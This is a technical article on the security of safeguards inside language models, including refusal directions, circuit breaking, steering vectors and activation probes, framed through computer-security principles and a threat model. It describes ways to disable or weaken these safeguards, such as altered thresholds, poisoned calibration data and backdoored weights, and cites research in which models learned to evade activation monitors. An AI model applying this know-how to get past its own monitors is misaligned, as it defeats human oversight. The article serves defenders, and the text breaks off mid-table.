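# Security of safety mechanisms inside AI models: threat models, tampering and protection

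## What a safety mechanism inside a model is

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is such a model with further training in holding a conversation. Developers want assistants to help with ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. They can add a filter, which is a separate program that inspects the text going into or out of the model. They can also build an *internal safety mechanism*, a safeguard inside the model that works through the numbers the model learned in training or the numbers it computes while answering.

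### From a request to a refusal

Before the model does anything, software cuts the request into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "ammonia" can take up something from "bleach" earlier in the sentence. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position by itself. Both parts add their result to the vector they received:

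x̃ = x + Attention(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

The *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what attention and the MLPs do. They stay the same for every user and request until somebody changes the file that holds them. The *activations* are the vectors the model computes while it processes a given text (the x above), and they differ between requests.

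In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, handled a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas, and the model refused, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. To trace the refusal, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", components that often respond to one recognisable concept, and worked backwards from the first word of its refusal. They repeated this on 200 harmful prompts and found that features for particular dangers activate features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, which in turn activate features deeper in the model that produce the refusal. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, because the copy is imperfect and the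 method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A safeguard can act on a model's input, activations, weights or output. An input filter can inspect the text before it reaches the first layer. Between layers, a program can score or alter the activations. The weights determine whether signs of danger lead to a refusal, and whether the model contains any knowledge of dangerous chemistry. An output filter can inspect the text produced after the last layer.

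### Safeguards in the weights

The most common internal mechanism is refusal learned in training. After the model has learned from a large body of general text (pretraining), developers train it further on examples or human preferences that favour declining harmful requests. The resulting behaviour is stored entirely in the weights, so there is no extra code to run and no stored vector or threshold to maintain. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests in a test that obtain a harmful answer. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) sum up earlier work by saying that refusal training suppresses unsafe abilities without erasing them. Its resistance to changes in the weights therefore needs a separate test.

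Part of the habit shows up as a direction in the activations. Researchers run a model on harmful and on harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and one token position, average each group and subtract:

d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful requests give (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is d = (3, 4). Dividing d by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). We find how far a request lies along this direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For the harmful requests, (3, 6) gives 6.6 and (5, 4) gives 6.2, while the harmless requests give 1.6 and 1.2.

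A *refusal direction* is a direction in a model's activation space along which its tendency to refuse rises or falls. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, later work found that families of directions forming cones in activation space can govern refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that mistaken refusals of safe requests lie along directions that vary with the task, so no single vector corrects them.

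Harmfulness also seems to have its own direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models harmless instructions, shifted the activations along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction, and asked whether the instruction could cause harm. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction made models decline harmless instructions but mostly didn't change their answer about harm.

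Other training methods target the internal states that lead to a harmful answer, whatever request produced them. The best-known is circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argue that after ordinary refusal training, the model can still reach the harmful states once a request gets past the initial refusal. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy against it with two penalties. On harmful text, the penalty is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations, with negative values counted as zero. On harmless text, it is the distance between them. Training therefore turns the harmful states at right angles to the original ones and keeps the harmless states in place. If the original activation was (3, 4), a new one of (4, −3) brings the harmful-text penalty to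 zero, since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

In its inventors' own tests on the open model Llama-3-8B, circuit breaking cut the attack success rate, averaged over ten test conditions, from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) still rates it a strong defence but notes that it causes too many refusals. A newer method, *HARC* (2026), instead trains the model to link its harmfulness and refusal directions. Like trained refusal, both methods depend on the weights alone, which also has drawbacks for the developer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a safeguard trained into the main model can have side effects on its performance and is harder to patch.

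Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, on the reasoning that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results, which are mixed. Filtering has greatly reduced what models know about biological risks, but one implementation had no useful effect on gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for download. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. One filter took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. It is not yet known whether filtering can help where the harmful skill and the useful one are nearly the same, as in hacking and network defence.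 The safeguard has no component that can be switched off at run time, but it depends on the filter having caught enough of the material and on nobody later teaching the model what was left out.

### Safeguards in the code that runs the model

Steering vectors and activation probes don't change the weights. They are part of the inference code, the software that loads the weights and runs the model.

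A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that this code adds to the activations to shift the model's behaviour:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is its strength and h' is the result. A common choice for v is a difference of means like the one above. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and a request whose activation is (2, 2). Its component along v is 2.8, which is closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. With α = 2.5, the new activation is (3.5, 4) and its component along v is 5.3. If v is a refusal direction, the model is now more likely to decline the request. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares steering with the two older ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations computed from them. Operators can apply, adjust or remove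 steering without retraining the model.

The protection that steering gives varies a good deal with its design. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled safely across seven categories of harm. The share was 72.4% without steering. Adding a vector raised it to 87.1%, one published method lowered it to 69.1%, and their own method raised it to 92.7%. Their method computes risk scores by comparing each activation with stored averages of safe and unsafe examples in every category, then uses the scores to set the direction and size of the shift.

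The safeguard depends on the stored vector, its strength α, the choice of layer, the code that adds the vector, and the particular weights it was computed for. If α is zero, the model still answers fluently but the safeguard is gone. A value like α, which sets what an internal mechanism does, is a *control signal*. Vectors added for other purposes can also interfere with the safeguard, since some of them happen to reduce refusal.

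An *activation probe* changes nothing in the model's computation. It is a small classifier that takes in the activations and scores them for a property such as harmful intent. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b), and the probe flags the input if p > τ

The weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled examples. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4, the harmful request at (3, 6) gets 6.6 − 4 = 2.6, so p = 0.93. The harmless one at (2, 0) gets −2.8, so p = 0.06. The request at (2, 2) gets −1.2, so p = 0.23, which means a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and a threshold of 0.2 flags it.

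A real prompt has one activation per token, and the probe has to combine them into one score. Averaging works badly on long inputs because one dangerous paragraph barely changes the average over a hundred harmless pages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on long prompts with designs that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens. A probe depends on w, b and τ, on the code that collects the activations, and on whatever acts on a flag, since a score alone doesn't block anything. It also depends on the model's weights staying the same as when the probe was trained.

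Choosing the threshold τ means trading missed harmful inputs against mistaken flags on harmless ones. The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering τ never reduces either rate. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 mistaken flags a day, and 0.1% means 1,000. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a scale that gives more space to the low end. Neither rate determines the attack success rate of the whole system, because a request that the probe misses may still trigger a trained refusal.

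### Inside the model or around it

An outside filter is often itself a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers placed one classifier on the guarded model's input and another on its output. The protection such a filter gives depends on its own weights and thresholds, and on all traffic being routed through it. The filter handles only text, so updating the guarded model does not leave the two mismatched, as it can with a probe that reads the model's activations.

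A separate classifier adds to the cost of inference because it is a second model to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. For a linear probe, they assume an illustrative figure of about 0.1%, because the guarded model has already computed the activations and only the probe's multiplication is new. In their tests, the better linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini, got results with probes comparable to those of a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

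Activations can also carry a signal that the text does not show. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the model's internal representation of harmfulness and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. On prompts that had used persuasion to stop the open model Qwen2 from refusing, their detector was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 17.8%. This case favours their detector, and they call the two competitive over the whole comparison. Still, activations and text do seem to provide different evidence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a probe and an outside classifier together can be more robust than either alone. The International AI Safety Report (2025) similarly describes developers as combining safeguards at several stages to limit the damage when one fails.

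The remaining reason concerns *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but, as Casper and colleagues note, disabling it is trivial for anyone who runs the model on their own machine. They can also remove a steering vector or a probe, because they choose the inference code. Learned refusal, disrupted harmful states and missing knowledge do come with the downloaded weights, because they result from training, but anyone with the means to train the model further can change them.

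## What computer security asks of a defence that shares the system it protects

Operating systems and antivirus programs run on the machine they protect, so anyone who takes control of the machine can also reach the defence. Safeguards inside a model have the same weakness. Security engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, and we can use their requirements to assess refusal training, steering vectors and probes.

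### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not protect against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's proposal to build the system around a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a table of what its user may do. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. If the entry for a clerk's program and the payroll file is "read", the mechanism lets the program read the file but not write to it.

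The mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be *always invoked*, meaning that no access bypasses it. Any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. The mechanism must also be *tamper-proof*, because its decisions can't be relied on once a user can alter it. Finally, it must be *small enough to verify*, because people can't know that it works correctly in every case unless they can analyse and test it completely.

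Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check during most of the operating system's own work, including work done on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

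Two of the panel's 1972 warnings still apply. Anderson held that a system designed without security is unlikely to become secure through later additions. He also argued that break-in tests can find flaws but are poor proof of safety, because a team that fails to get in has shown only that the system's security is unknown.

### What else has to hold

The reference monitor depends on much outside itself, including a reliable way to identify users, physical protection for the machine, and builders who have not left a hidden way in. A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of all components whose failure would break its security. "Trusted" here means that security depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy.

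For an activation probe on a hosted model, the trusted computing base includes the probe, the model, the inference code, the operating system, and the accounts of any staff who can change them. The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure systems also require someone to enter the security parameters correctly. A steering strength set to zero by mistake would break that condition even if all the code were correct.

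A small trusted computing base is practical to check carefully. In 2009 researchers proved that the C code of seL4, a very small kernel, does what its specification requires. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control over the machine. Few systems are small enough for such a proof, so designers also rely on rules of thumb. The best-known list is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which presents eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Several apply directly to a model's safeguards.

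*Economy of mechanism* is the advice to keep the design small and simple, because a flaw that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use and people have to find it by inspection.

*Fail-safe defaults* means granting access only where a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out someone entitled to access, who then complains. A system that lists what to forbid tends to fail by letting people through unnoticed. Most safeguards in language models work by exclusion, so the assistant answers unless something marks the request as harmful. If a steering vector fails to load, the assistant still answers, and users have no reason to report a fault.

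*Complete mediation* is close to Anderson's "always invoked", but Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are also skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A system whose probe scores only the first message of a conversation does this, because it relies on that score for every later message.

*Least privilege* means that each person and program gets only the access needed for the job. An engineer who adjusts a steering vector for tone does not need permission to edit the one that supports refusal. *Separation of privilege* means that access requires two separate authorisations, so that one mistake or one dishonest employee is not enough to grant it. An operator could apply this by requiring two people to approve any change to a probe's threshold.

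*Open design* is the principle that a mechanism should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works. Cryptographers call it Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it for military ciphers in 1883. Only a key should be secret, because a key is easier to protect than a design and outside reviewers can then examine everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it is unrealistic to try to keep a widely distributed system secret, and open-weight models are about as widely distributed as software can be.

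It is hard to identify what could serve as the key in a model's defence. Unlike a cipher's key, which is a random number that its owner can replace at any time, a refusal direction follows from the model's weights and a set of examples, so someone with the weights and similar examples can compute a close substitute. It is still sensible to keep a steering vector or a probe's weights confidential, but a defender should test the mechanism on the assumption that the attacker has them.

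Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the *work factor*, the effort needed to get past a mechanism, which the defender compares with the attacker's resources. A person would take a very long time to type all 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords at a terminal, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Tamper resistance is a work factor because it is the effort needed to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful. Saltzer and Schroeder caution that few computer protections allow such a calculation, because attackers look for a flaw instead of trying every possibility. Similarly, people who test a model's safeguards can report how much effort their own attacks took, but an easier attack may exist.

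### Watching from inside or outside

Anderson's requirements leave open where a monitor should run. Designers of intrusion detectors, which watch a computer for signs of a break-in, have had to choose between running them on that computer and running them elsewhere on the network. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) compares these options by how easily an intruder can evade or attack the detector. Evading it means disguising harmful activity so that the detector does not recognise it, and attacking it means tampering with the detector or something it relies on. A detector on the computer itself is difficult to evade because it has access to files, memory and running programs, but an intruder who takes over the computer can disable it or make it give false reports. A detector elsewhere on the network is much harder to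 attack but much easier to evade, because it can inspect only network traffic.

Their solution was to run the computer as a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer inside a real one. A thin layer of software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine and has complete access to its memory and devices. A detector placed outside the virtual machine can use that access to inspect everything inside, but the software inside cannot alter the detector. They named this *virtual machine introspection*. Its security depends on the hypervisor, which they argued is simple enough to build correctly, since researchers had built some in about 30,000 lines of code.

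They built a prototype, Livewire, and ran known attacks against the machine it was watching. A module that searched memory for the signatures of known malicious programs found every attack it had a signature for. At first it also raised false alarms, because a signature that worked well for checking files was too general for searching all of memory. Their design also handled detector crashes better. When a detector on the computer itself crashes, it usually *fails open*, meaning that the computer keeps running unguarded. Network detectors often do too, because cutting the connection would affect many other machines. With Livewire, the hypervisor could pause the virtual machine until the detector was running again. The operator of a probe must likewise decide whether the inference code withholds the answer or sends it anyway when no score arrives.

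Outside monitoring has a weakness that is important for probes. The hypervisor can read raw memory, but the detector needs a map of the operating system's data structures to interpret it. If an intruder rearranges those structures, the map becomes wrong and the detector can miss the intrusion. The difference between raw data and its meaning is called the *semantic gap*, and Srinivasan's *Elevating Virtual Machine Introspection for Fine-grained Process Monitoring* lists it among the limits of placing security tools outside. A probe is in a similar position because it reads raw activations, and its weights are in effect a map of one particular version of a model.

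Monitoring from outside the virtual machine is also slow, because every check requires a switch out of the machine and back. *Lares* (2008) proposed placing protected hooks inside the virtual machine to pass events to a security tool in another one. This design still required switching, which made it too slow for frequent events. Sharif, Lee and colleagues therefore moved the monitor back inside in *Secure In-VM Monitoring Using Hardware Virtualization* (2009), placing it in a region of memory that the hypervisor protects. From there the monitor can read the operating system's memory, but the operating system cannot read or change the monitor's. Programs can enter the region only through fixed gates, where a check identifies the calling hook.

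In a test that monitored the creation of new processes, their design added 13% overhead, compared with 690% for an outside monitor. For monitoring system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, the overheads averaged 4.15% and 46.10% over a set of benchmark programs. So a monitor can be close to what it watches and still be hard to disable, as long as something more privileged controls the memory it occupies. This is encouraging for probes, although an operator would have to measure the overhead again on the chips that run a language model. Bushouse observed in *Cloud-ready Hypervisor-based Security* that, even on conventional computers, such systems had not become routine in production after fifteen years of research.

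An operating-system kernel often has no more privileged layer to protect it, so its developers build defences into the kernel itself. *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes defences for a worst case in which an attacker can read and write the kernel's memory at will. The main one is to leave as little of that memory writable as possible. Program code is read-only, and values set once at start-up become read-only afterwards. The developers also want values that change rarely to be writable only during an update. An administrator's account can normally load new code into the kernel, but an operator can forbid this or accept only code with a valid signature.

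The Linux developers distinguish these fixed barriers from *probabilistic* defences, which work only until the attacker learns a secret, such as the location of the kernel's code in memory. Steering vectors and thresholds also change rarely, so inference code could load them once and lock them. Hiding which layer a steering vector acts on would be only a probabilistic defence.

### What intruders do to endpoint security software

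Endpoint security software, the successor to antivirus, runs on a company's laptops and servers and reports suspicious activity. It offers the longest practical record of a defence that shares a machine with its adversary. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigated in 2025. Investigators recorded attackers disabling or modifying security tools at a rate of 10.2%, and impairing defences more broadly, which includes switching off firewalls and logs, at 16.5%. Mandiant does not state the base for these rates, but it is presumably all the intrusions it investigated. The true rates could be higher, because investigators also recorded attackers removing traces at a rate of 24.8%, and some of those traces may have been of tampering. The figures also cover only incidents serious enough for somebody to call in Mandiant, so they do not describe break-ins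 in general.

Ransomware groups, which encrypt or steal data and demand payment, have a particular reason to disable security software before they strike. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again* reports that they increasingly do so, and that in 2024 they succeeded "at an alarming rate". Besides tampering with security software, these groups use what Garfinkel and Rosenblum call evasion, which leaves the software running. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* reports that ransomware groups were deliberately blending in with ordinary administrators by using the remote-access tools already on the network.

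Other intruders work where there is no monitor. Mandiant describes an espionage group that operated from network appliances unable to run endpoint security software. According to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026), attackers now target hypervisors to get beneath the defences inside virtual machines. Moving a monitor outside the system it protects gives attackers a reason to target the outside layer, so that layer needs its own protection.

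Vendors have responded in part by requiring a password to remove their software. Cynet, which sells security software, advises customers in its *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* (2026) to guard that password as closely as their most sensitive secrets. Cisco Talos suggests that defenders check whether their software can raise an alert when somebody disables it. Saltzer and Schroeder had discussed a version of this idea as *compromise recording*, in which a reliable record of a breach partly makes up for failing to prevent it. They thought it was hard to achieve in computers because a clever attacker can undo the record. The equivalent for a model would be an alert sent to a separate machine whenever a steering strength or threshold changes or a probe stops producing scores.

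### The requirements applied to five mechanisms

The table below applies Anderson's three requirements and Kerckhoffs's principle to the five kinds of mechanism in the previous section. "Tamper-proof" here means resistant to someone who can already write to the weights, the activations or the inference code. The judgements are based on how each mechanism works, not on test results.

| Mechanism | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? | Safe if the design is public? |
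|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | **Partly.** The weights process every request, but a harmful request may fail to trigger the refusal. | **No.** Further training can change the weights that produce it, and edits to the activations can suppress it. | **No.** It is spread through the same weights as the model's other abilities. | **Partly.** Developers can publish the training method, but anyone with the weights can study the refusal and alter it. |
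| Circuit breaking | **Partly.** It acts on harmful internal states whatever the request, but training may have missed some of those states. | **No.** Further training can move the disrupted states again. | **No.** Developers can measure the change on sample texts but cannot list every harmful state. | **Partly.** Its inventors published the method, but access to the weights makes gaps in its coverage easier to find. |
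| Filtered pretraining data | **Mostly.** Missing knowledge is missing for every request, unless the filter let some through or the user supplies it. | **Partly.** There is no component to switch off, but later training can teach the missing material. | **Partly.** People can inspect the filter and sample the data, but cannot prove that the model is unable to work out what they removed. | **Mostly.** Knowing which topics developers removed does not supply the knowledge. |
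| Steering vector | **Depends on the code.** Every route to the model has to include the addition, even backup servers and test versions. | **No.** One changed number can cancel it, though operators can restrict who is able to write that number. | **Partly.** The addition takes a few lines of code, but its effects on later layers are hard to analyse. | **Partly.** The formula can be public, but someone who knows the vector may find requests that it does not affect. |
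| Activation probe | **Depends on the code.** It has to collect activations for every request and act on every flag. | **No.** A raised threshold silences it, and a changed model can make its scores meaningless. | **Partly.** A linear probe is a short calculation, but nobody can check every activation it might receive. | **Partly.** The method can be public, but its exact weights would let an attacker measure how close a request comes to a flag. |

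No safety mechanism inside a model is tamper-proof by its own construction. External measures can protect a steering vector or a probe, including file permissions, locked memory and a check that the running model is the approved one. The same measures protect trained safeguards while the developer hosts the model. Once the weights are public, the only remaining protection is the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to defeat the mechanism.

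Of the five defences in the table, filtered data does best and is the only one that developers build in from the start of training. This fits Anderson's warning about later additions, but it is weak support because the results of filtering have been so mixed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reference monitor has a clear boundary, because engineers can identify the code that belongs to it and the hardware can keep everything else out. Nobody can draw such a boundary around a model's learned refusal. To refuse to write an advertisement for mixing bleach with ammonia, a model uses knowledge of chemistry that it also needs to answer harmless questions about cleaning. Researchers can use a refusal direction to study or change this behaviour, but the direction does not identify a separate part of the model.

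Linux developers have a firm rule that the kernel must never run code from a user's area of memory. A language model has no comparable separation between its defences and the text they inspect, because attention combines the user's words with the developer's instructions in the same vectors that determine whether the model refuses. A probe computes its score separately, but its input comes from the same mixture, so a user can influence the score through the wording of a request.

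A model is easier to protect than an operating system in one respect, because a user's text changes the activations but cannot overwrite the weights, a steering vector or a threshold. If a request gets past the safeguards, they remain in place for the next user, whereas an intruder who takes over a kernel can keep control of it. This advantage shrinks if the model works as an agent with access to the machines that run it.

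The deeper difference is that nobody has specified exactly which requests the model should refuse. An access table states whether the clerk's program may write to the payroll file, so "correct in every case" has a definite meaning and engineers can try to prove it. No such table exists for harmful requests. A toxicology student and a poisoner may send the same sentence, and the model may lack the context to tell them apart. Developers train the model on examples of what to refuse, and it generalises from them in ways they did not specify. They can measure its error rate on a sample of requests, but an attacker can choose requests unlike those in the sample.

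A defender therefore has two separate jobs. The first is to check the code around the model. This is conventional software, so engineers can state exactly what it should do, for example that no answer is released before the probe has scored it, or that α never falls below a set value. They can review such properties and in some cases prove them. The second job is to find out whether the score is right and whether the shifted activations lead to a refusal. Engineers have to test for this, and Anderson's view of the failed break-in still applies to those tests.

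## List who could reach the mechanism and what they could change

A *threat model* is a statement of what a defender is protecting, from whom, and what access and resources the defender assumes those people have. Test results mean little without one, because a probe that no customer can fool by rewording a request may still offer no protection against an engineer who can raise its threshold.

An imaginary company hosts a chat model using weights licensed from another developer, which sends an update every few months. A steering vector makes the model more likely to refuse, and a probe blocks the answer when its score passes a threshold. Business customers can pay for a copy fine-tuned on their own data, and a cloud provider owns the servers.

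The company should first define what the safeguards have to achieve. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests turning each rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards and stating the threat actors and assumptions with it. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Our company might require that its safeguards stop customers from getting detailed help with chemical weapons, and that the probe flag no more than 0.1% of harmless requests. Without the limit on mistaken flags, an attack that made the probe flag everything would not count as a failure.

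### What needs protecting

The next step is to list everything that could break the requirement if changed. This includes the model's weights, which all its internal safeguards depend on; the steering vector, its layer and its strength α; and the probe's weights and threshold τ.

The *calibration data*, the stored harmless prompts the company uses to set τ, is easy to overlook. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, contaminated 10 of 1,000 such prompts and recomputed the threshold. The probe itself was unchanged, but with the new threshold it flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

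The inference code is also an asset, including its default settings and any switches that engineers use for testing. The update channel, which carries new weights, code and settings to the servers, is another. The last asset is the hardware, since a fault in memory can change a stored number. *TERMon* (2026), a design for monitoring AI on small devices, assumes an attacker who can flip individual bits in the memory that holds the weights.

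For each asset, the company should note whether it has to stay unaltered, secret or both. The threshold has to stay unaltered, but the safeguard should still work if an attacker learns it. Harmful prompts reserved for testing also have to stay secret, because someone who knows them can make sure a weakened model still passes.

### Who could reach it

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers of generative models by what they control: the training data, the model's weights, the documents and web pages the model reads, or only the queries they send. For an internal safety mechanism, it helps to identify the roles that give people each kind of control.

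Most people who deal with the company can only send prompts, so they can normally change only the model's activations. Someone who plants text in a web page that the model later reads can do much the same, even without an account.

A fine-tuning customer chooses the training data for a private copy of the model. The customer never sees the weights, but the training changes them, so Vassilev and colleagues count a public fine-tuning service as a way to control the model. The steering vector and probe stay the same, but nobody has checked whether they still work with the changed weights.

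A supplier can change whatever it delivers. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists people who could substitute an altered weights file: a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over the publishing account, or someone between the download site and the user. Public platforms also host many ready-made steering vectors, some in file formats that can be unsafe to load, according to *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026). *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) warns that the shared example texts people use to compute vectors are also a weak point. Our company computes its own vector, so it has no vector supplier, but it still has to know where its example texts came from.

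An insider can reach nearly everything, and so can an intruder who takes over the servers or the cloud provider that owns them. The AI company xAI had two such cases with its chatbot Grok in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that in February an employee changed Grok's standing instructions, thinking it would help, without asking anyone to confirm the change. Grok then temporarily ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the second case, xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the instructions and got around the code review meant to catch it. A threshold in a settings file is no harder to edit than these written instructions.

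Anyone with open weights has a complete copy of the model and can change anything in it, for as long as they like, without the company knowing. If the company hosts the model and keeps the weights private, nobody should have this kind of access, but a thief who copied the weights would.

The model itself belongs on the list if training has rewarded it for getting past a monitor, whether or not it intends to do so. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe flags it, training favours anything that lowers the probe's score, so the activations may change while the harmful behaviour stays. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that such training can teach a model to evade some activation monitors.

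People can also gain more access than they were given. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says that a few contractors with access to Anthropic's models for data labelling exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assignments. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A threat model that listed these contractors only as data labellers would have missed this route to the models.

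### What an attacker might want

An attacker may want to disable the safeguard altogether. This is the most obvious aim and often the easiest to detect, because a single test request that the probe should flag can reveal it.

Tampering is harder to notice when it weakens a safeguard for only one topic. Suppose the company tests the probe on ten topics, with equal numbers of prompts, and it catches 90% on each. If the rate for one topic falls to 40%, the overall rate falls only to 85%, which the company may put down to chance. Shire and Kim showed that an attacker who controls a model update can sometimes cause such a drop without setting off checks on overall performance. The company therefore needs to measure the detection rate for each topic it cares about.

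Other attackers may try to make the safeguard flag so much harmless use that its operators switch it off. Vassilev and colleagues class interference with other people's use of a system as an attack on *availability*. Zhang and Xiong (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, warned that attackers could exploit a safeguard's false alarms. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that attackers can also slow down filters that reason at length before deciding. A linear probe does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it is much less exposed to this slowdown, but it can still produce false alarms.

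Finally, an attacker may want to change the mechanism unnoticed and use the change later. Tests of behaviour may miss the change if they don't include the requests it affects, so the company also has to compare the running files and settings with approved copies. Reading the probe's weights, even without altering them, can be a step towards any of these aims.

### Damage without an attacker

Well-meaning developers already have access and can do the same damage. The incident in The Next Web's headline is the clearest case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

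Anthropic later had another model search every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The harm was therefore probably small, but the failure lasted eleven months because the same switch had disabled the records that would have revealed it. The switch would also have disabled a probe.

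Changes made for unrelated reasons can also weaken a safeguard. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined steering vectors meant to make a model more compliant or have it answer in the JSON data format. These vectors could raise the risk from users who could only send prompts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for fine-tuning. A malicious user may train a model on harmful examples to remove its refusals, but a developer who trains it on harmless data for an ordinary task may also weaken them, and then offer the model to the public.

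A threat model should therefore include well-meaning developers as well as attackers. Anthropic has since drawn a similar conclusion and, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports building controls that keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### The hosted model, position by position

The company can now list which assets someone in each position could affect, as in the table below. "Change" means they could alter the asset. "Mismatch" means they could not alter it but could make it wrong for the model it runs on.

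| Position | Weights | Vector and strength | Probe and threshold | Calibration data | Inference code | Update channel | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who sends prompts | No | No | No | Change, if it comes from live traffic | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning customer | Change, in own copy | Mismatch | Mismatch | Change, if it comes from live traffic | No | No | No |
| Supplier of weights or data | Change | Mismatch | Mismatch | Change | No | Change what it carries | No |
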